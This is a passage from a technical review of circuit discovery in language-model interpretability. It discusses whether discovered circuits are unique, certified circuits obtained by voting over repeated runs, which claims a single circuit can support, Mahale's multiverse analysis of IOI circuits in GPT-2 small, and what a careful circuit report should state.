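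The result changes if each node's replacement value can come from a different input. The nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$ and normally cancel, but they don't cancel if one value comes from an input with $x_1 = 1$ and the other from an input with $x_1 = 0$. A circuit then has to include all five nodes whose values can change, so the unique smallest circuit is $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$. As in the OR network, the smallest circuit is unique because the stricter test requires everything that could affect the output.

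Hadad and colleagues also need mixed replacements of this kind to guarantee that adding components never breaks a working circuit. The guarantee holds if the range of replacements also covers the range of inputs. A single greedy pass then ends in a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without breaking it.

The same condition lets them find the smallest circuit using *blocking sets*. A blocking set is a group of components such that a circuit fails if it leaves out all of them. The smallest selection that includes at least one component from every blocking set is a smallest circuit. In the OR network under zero ablation, the only blocking set is $\{A, B\}$, so $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are both smallest circuits. If an ablated copy can take its value from the opposite input, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are each blocking sets, so the smallest circuit is $\{A, B\}$.

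Listing only the small blocking sets gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit works. So the worst-case results don't rule out proving that a circuit is the smallest possible in particular small networks. But other circuits of the same size may also work.

### Voting over repeated runs

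*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that small changes to the dataset won't change which components belong to a circuit. The method deletes each prompt with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs a circuit search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this many times. A component goes into the circuit if the share of runs that select it is above a threshold $\tau$, and stays out if the share that reject it is above $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains and omits the component from the circuit.

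The guarantee covers up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

Added prompts can affect a run only if at least one of them survives the random deletion. With $r$ added prompts, this happens with probability $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most that much. If the share starts above $\tau$ and falls by at most $\tau - 0.5$, it stays above one half.

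With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, for example, $r$ is 5. If the dataset has 1,000 prompts, each search uses only about 100 of them, and the guarantee covers changes to five. A higher deletion rate covers more changes but leaves each search with less data. The theorem's conclusion that the decision stays the same also seems slightly too strong. In this example, the share could fall from 0.95 to 0.54, which is still a majority but is below $\tau$, so the method would abstain on the new dataset.

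Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Many edges in an ordinary EAP-IG circuit may therefore appear only because of the particular prompts used to find it.

A stable circuit need not be unique. If a search of the OR network always returns $\{B\}$, the method will certify that $B$ is in the circuit and $A$ is not. If the search picks $A$ or $B$ at random, each gets about half the votes, so the method abstains on both and returns an empty circuit. The guarantee covers each component's membership separately, not whether the selected components work together.

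*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends a simpler vote, which keeps the edges that most runs select. The result may be a circuit that no run found, and it can fail even if every run found a perfect one. Suppose three copies feed an OR and each run keeps one at random. Over many runs, each copy appears in about a third of them, so none gets a majority and the vote removes all three. With two copies and an odd number of runs, one copy always gets a majority, and the resulting circuit works.

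Researchers therefore have to test a majority circuit as they would any new one. The majority circuits for the copying task passed this test in the four larger Pythia models. On subject-verb agreement, the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy in all five models. If these tasks involved many three-way ties, the majority circuits should have done much worse, unless ACDC broke most of the ties the same way each time.

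## What may be claimed from one discovered circuit?

Most circuit studies report one circuit for a task. A researcher might use it to claim that its edges suffice for the task under a stated ablation, that the model uses them in normal runs, that they are necessary for the task, or that they are the mechanism.

### Four claims about IOI

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence for IOI in GPT-2 small |
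|---|---|---|
| The edges suffice | A good faithfulness score on new prompts, under a stated ablation and metric | Many circuits qualify |
| The model uses them | Measurements taken while the rest of the model runs normally | Good for the name movers, poor for the three-edge circuit |
| The task needs them | The model fails without them, and searches that exclude them find no working circuit | Mixed |
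| They are the mechanism | All of the above, and a thorough search for rivals that finds none | None for the whole task |

Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on the test. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found produce a smaller logit difference than the full model under node ablation and a larger one under edge ablation.

To show that the model uses a component, a researcher has to measure what the component does in a run with nothing removed. In such a run, the main name movers raise the right name's logit. Head 10.7, the last step of the three-edge circuit, lowers it, even though that circuit usually picks the right name when everything else is turned off. Removing a component is a poor test of whether the model uses it, because other components can take over, as the backup name movers do.

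A set of edges is necessary for a task in a weak sense if removing it makes the model fail. It is necessary in a stronger sense if every working circuit contains it. The two low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 are each necessary only in the weak sense. Removing either one makes GPT-2 fail, but each works without most of the other's edges.

Edges or neurons can also suffice without being necessary in either sense. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for the neurons behind 16 next-word predictions in simple stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. So in at least three cases, the circuit could make the prediction alone, but removing it left more than a fifth of the word's probability.

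Calling a circuit *the* mechanism also requires searching for alternatives and stating which ones count. He et al. came closest to such a search for IOI by testing every pair of heads, but they tested only which heads carry the answer at the last token.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Associational* evidence shows that two things vary together. *Interventional* evidence shows what happens on average when someone changes one of them. A *counterfactual* claim is about what would have happened in one particular case. The paper counts activation patching as interventional evidence and argues that necessity is a counterfactual claim, which patching alone can't establish.

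A researcher can run a language model on a prompt with certain edges intact, then run it again on the same prompt without them. Counterfactuals are harder to check in medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. For circuits, the harder problem is deciding what to replace the missing activations with and what else to hold fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. By their main count, 53.5% of the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Language models rated the claims, and seven models given the same instructions produced figures from 34% to 66%. The count depends heavily on how one reads words such as "encodes", which counts as one of the strongest claims in the rating guide but as an association in the paper's own checklist.

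### Underdetermination and pluralism

Philosophers of science say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory when incompatible theories fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of classical physics that posit different underlying entities but predict the same result for every experiment.

Ties between circuits are often shallower than this. In the network with two copies feeding an OR, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tie under zero ablation, but forcing one node to a fixed value separates them. The evidence leaves the choice open only because the researcher ran a limited set of tests. Researchers can also read every weight in a network and repeat any run, so they already have a complete description of it and only need to decide which shorter description to prefer.

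*Explanatory pluralism* is the view that several explanations of one phenomenon can be right at once, because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Some of the disagreement between circuits is of this kind. A circuit of heads and a circuit of neurons describe the same model at different levels of detail. A circuit found with zero ablation has to explain why the model predicts a name at all, while one found by replacing activations with their mean over IOI prompts only has to explain which name it predicts.

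Pluralism doesn't apply to the 85 circuits in the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues kept both the behaviour to explain and the way of simplifying it the same.

### Four positions on uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic option, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Under this option, it doesn't matter if two circuits do this equally well. They point out that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds, arguing that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the model even if they rely on dormant pathways.

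Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests is a guide to other cases only if it rules out explanations that would pass those tests and fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. Even a pragmatist can accept several circuits only if they lead to the same predictions about the interventions that people intend to make. Someone who relies on $\{A\}$, for example, will wrongly predict that the OR network fails without $A$.

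*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats each circuit as a sample from a class of interchangeable ones, and compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can do the same job. Its best evidence is that the Pythia circuits transferred between common and rare words. The edges common to all conditions were also fairly stable. Between 57% and 82% of them appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges found in only one condition. On this view, researchers should describe what the circuits in a class share.

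Circuits are interchangeable only relative to a particular test. $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ belong to the same class if we compare their outputs under zero ablation, but to different classes if we force $A$ to 0. Joshi and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of identifiability. They say that evidence narrows the explanations to a class whose members we can't distinguish with the available experiments, and that new kinds of experiment can split that class.

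Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no circuit is privileged. They propose that behaviour comes from many partly redundant mechanisms, and that each discovered circuit is one valid example. They reject the usual assumption that each capability has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, which they call the *Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis*. They argue that repeated searches should converge on a privileged circuit if there were one, but their 20 penalised IOI circuits shared only 11 edges.

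Those 11 edges still get most prompts right on their own, though, and the search found no accurate circuit when it had to exclude three of them. A search can also fail to converge because its test is too permissive. Removing either low-overlap circuit makes GPT-2 fail, which is evidence against the two being independent routes. The results show that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task alone, but not that the intact model spreads the task across all of them.

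There may also be a single mechanism that the usual criteria are too weak to find. Méloux and colleagues come closest to this position, though they don't claim that such a mechanism exists. They suggest stricter criteria from causal abstraction, under which an explanation has to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. The OR network supports this approach, because interventions on single nodes leave $\{A, B\}$ as the only correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since a completely different explanation would be rejected just because it has one extra node.

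However, a stricter test may leave only explanations that are too large to understand. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that uniqueness may require assumptions that real networks don't satisfy. This position is still a research program and has not yet been shown to hold in language models.

### One task, 15,840 ways to analyse it

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what non-uniqueness would mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. If a company used a circuit for this, a second analyst with the same model and tools should reach a compatible conclusion.

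The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and crossed seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

- six objectives for scoring edges (a seventh crashed every time)
- seven ablations
- four kinds of corrupted prompt, for the five ablations that use one
- four metrics for judging a circuit
- three thresholds for choosing its size
- two prompt variants
- five random seeds, which select the prompts

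This gives 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

Differences in circuit size explain most of that low overlap. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%. We calculate from the sizes Mahale reports that in 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs could not overlap by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

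A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the regulator. In the main version, the statement said whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Nine different statements appeared. Mahale measured their instability by the *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements:

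$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of combinations that give statement $c$, and $N$ is the total. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the combinations agree on it, depending on how much disagreement the regulator tolerates. None of the versions reached even 80%.

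Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. The reported results don't show what would happen if a regulator fixed the metric, ablation and corrupted prompts together. This matters because different ablations test different things, so they can yield different circuits.

Size was again the largest factor. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate averaged 27.1%. Random circuits of equal size had a rate of 38.2%, so the searches did better than chance. All the circuits with 5,000 edges led to the same statement, as did all those with 10,000, but circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer had flip rates of 34% to 58% with the main version of the statement.

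Mahale says that "early layers" and "late layers" contradict each other, which is true of them as official statements, but they may be compatible accounts of IOI. Wang and colleagues' circuit has heads that detect the repeated name and later heads that write the answer, so an analyst could describe it either way, depending on which part contains more of the selected edges.

### Were the circuits interchangeable?

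The circuits might still have been different samples of one mechanism. To check, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two circuits that each get 90% of prompts right, but make unrelated mistakes, agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of prompts and have a kappa of 0. In this study kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

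Mahale's study and the Pythia study compared very different sets of circuits, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit reached at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, the smallest circuits averaged 51% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, and a third of the combinations that yielded a circuit yielded one this small. We would not expect two circuits that answer at random to get the same prompts right.

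*Comprehensiveness*, one of the four metrics, may explain how such poor circuits passed. It usually measures the damage from removing a circuit, and it accounts for 52% of the remaining combinations. Removing a few edges can make GPT-2 fail at IOI even if those edges can't do the task alone.

Poor circuits don't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy averaged up to 95%. When accuracy is that high, kappa depends on a few mistakes. If one circuit is right on every prompt, its kappa with any imperfect circuit is exactly 0, even if the other is right on 99%. The circuits in a pair may also have been tested on different prompts, because the seed selects the prompts and Mahale doesn't mention using a common set for this comparison. If so, even identical circuits could have a kappa near 0.

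The studies also differed in what they varied. The main Pythia experiment changed only the words in the prompts and kept the search method and ablation fixed, while Mahale changed all three. The tasks also differed, and Rai and colleagues found that circuits for copying always transferred between variants, while circuits for IOI usually didn't.

A transfer test compares accuracy, not individual mistakes. Two circuits that each get 88% of prompts right could fail on completely different prompts and still transfer perfectly. So the Pythia results don't show that the circuits behave identically, and Mahale's results don't show that good circuits for one well-defined question work differently. A fairer comparison would use only accurate IOI circuits found with the same ablation and metric, and compare their mistakes on the same prompts. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not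 run it by August 2026.

### What a careful report should state

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a good score doesn't show that a causal claim is right unless researchers also state their assumptions. They list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal route, patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain what would change if it failed.

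None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the raters saw only the abstracts and basic details of those, so they could have missed a section in the main text.

For a circuit, a careful report should include:

1. **The claim.** Say whether the evidence supports sufficiency, use, necessity or uniqueness.
2. **The ablation.** Give the replacement values, the prompts behind any mean, and the parts of the model left running. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) repeated its main experiment with three ablations and got the same result each time.
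3. **The metric.** Say what it compares, and give the scores of the full model and of random circuits.
4. **The granularity.** Say whether the units are heads, edges or neurons, and whether the test kept only the selected edges. Even merging or separating a head's query and key inputs may matter, which is one of the choices that *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies while keeping the models fixed.
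5. **The number of runs.** Say what changed between them, how much the circuits overlapped, and how well the worst one did.
6. **The alternatives sought.** Describe any attempt to find a different circuit, including failed ones.

Researchers often have no evidence on the last two points. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about minimal circuits and applies it to a toy IOI explanation. The explanation passed most checks but failed the two about repeating the search from different starting points and exploring ties during pruning.

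A report should also include the tests that a circuit failed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for example, reports that its circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps activations wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

Mahale would also report the share of reasonable analyses that lead to the same statement. That share should be compared with a random baseline, because all random circuits with 1,000 or more edges in Mahale's study gave the same statement, so they would pass any agreement threshold without explaining anything.

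Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that recovers 87% of the logit difference on sentences from 15 templates. To test it, they replaced every other head's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, and left the MLP blocks intact. Ablating edges instead raises the figure to nearly 150%. When a greedy search chose the most damaging heads to remove, the circuit's logit difference was as much as 3.09 away from the model's, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Later searches with zero ablation found two other circuits that always rank the right name higher and overlap by 4.1%. The evidence supports the claim that the 26 heads are sufficient under the original ablation, and it shows that the name movers contribute in normal runs. It doesn't show that the task needs these heads or that they are the only mechanism.
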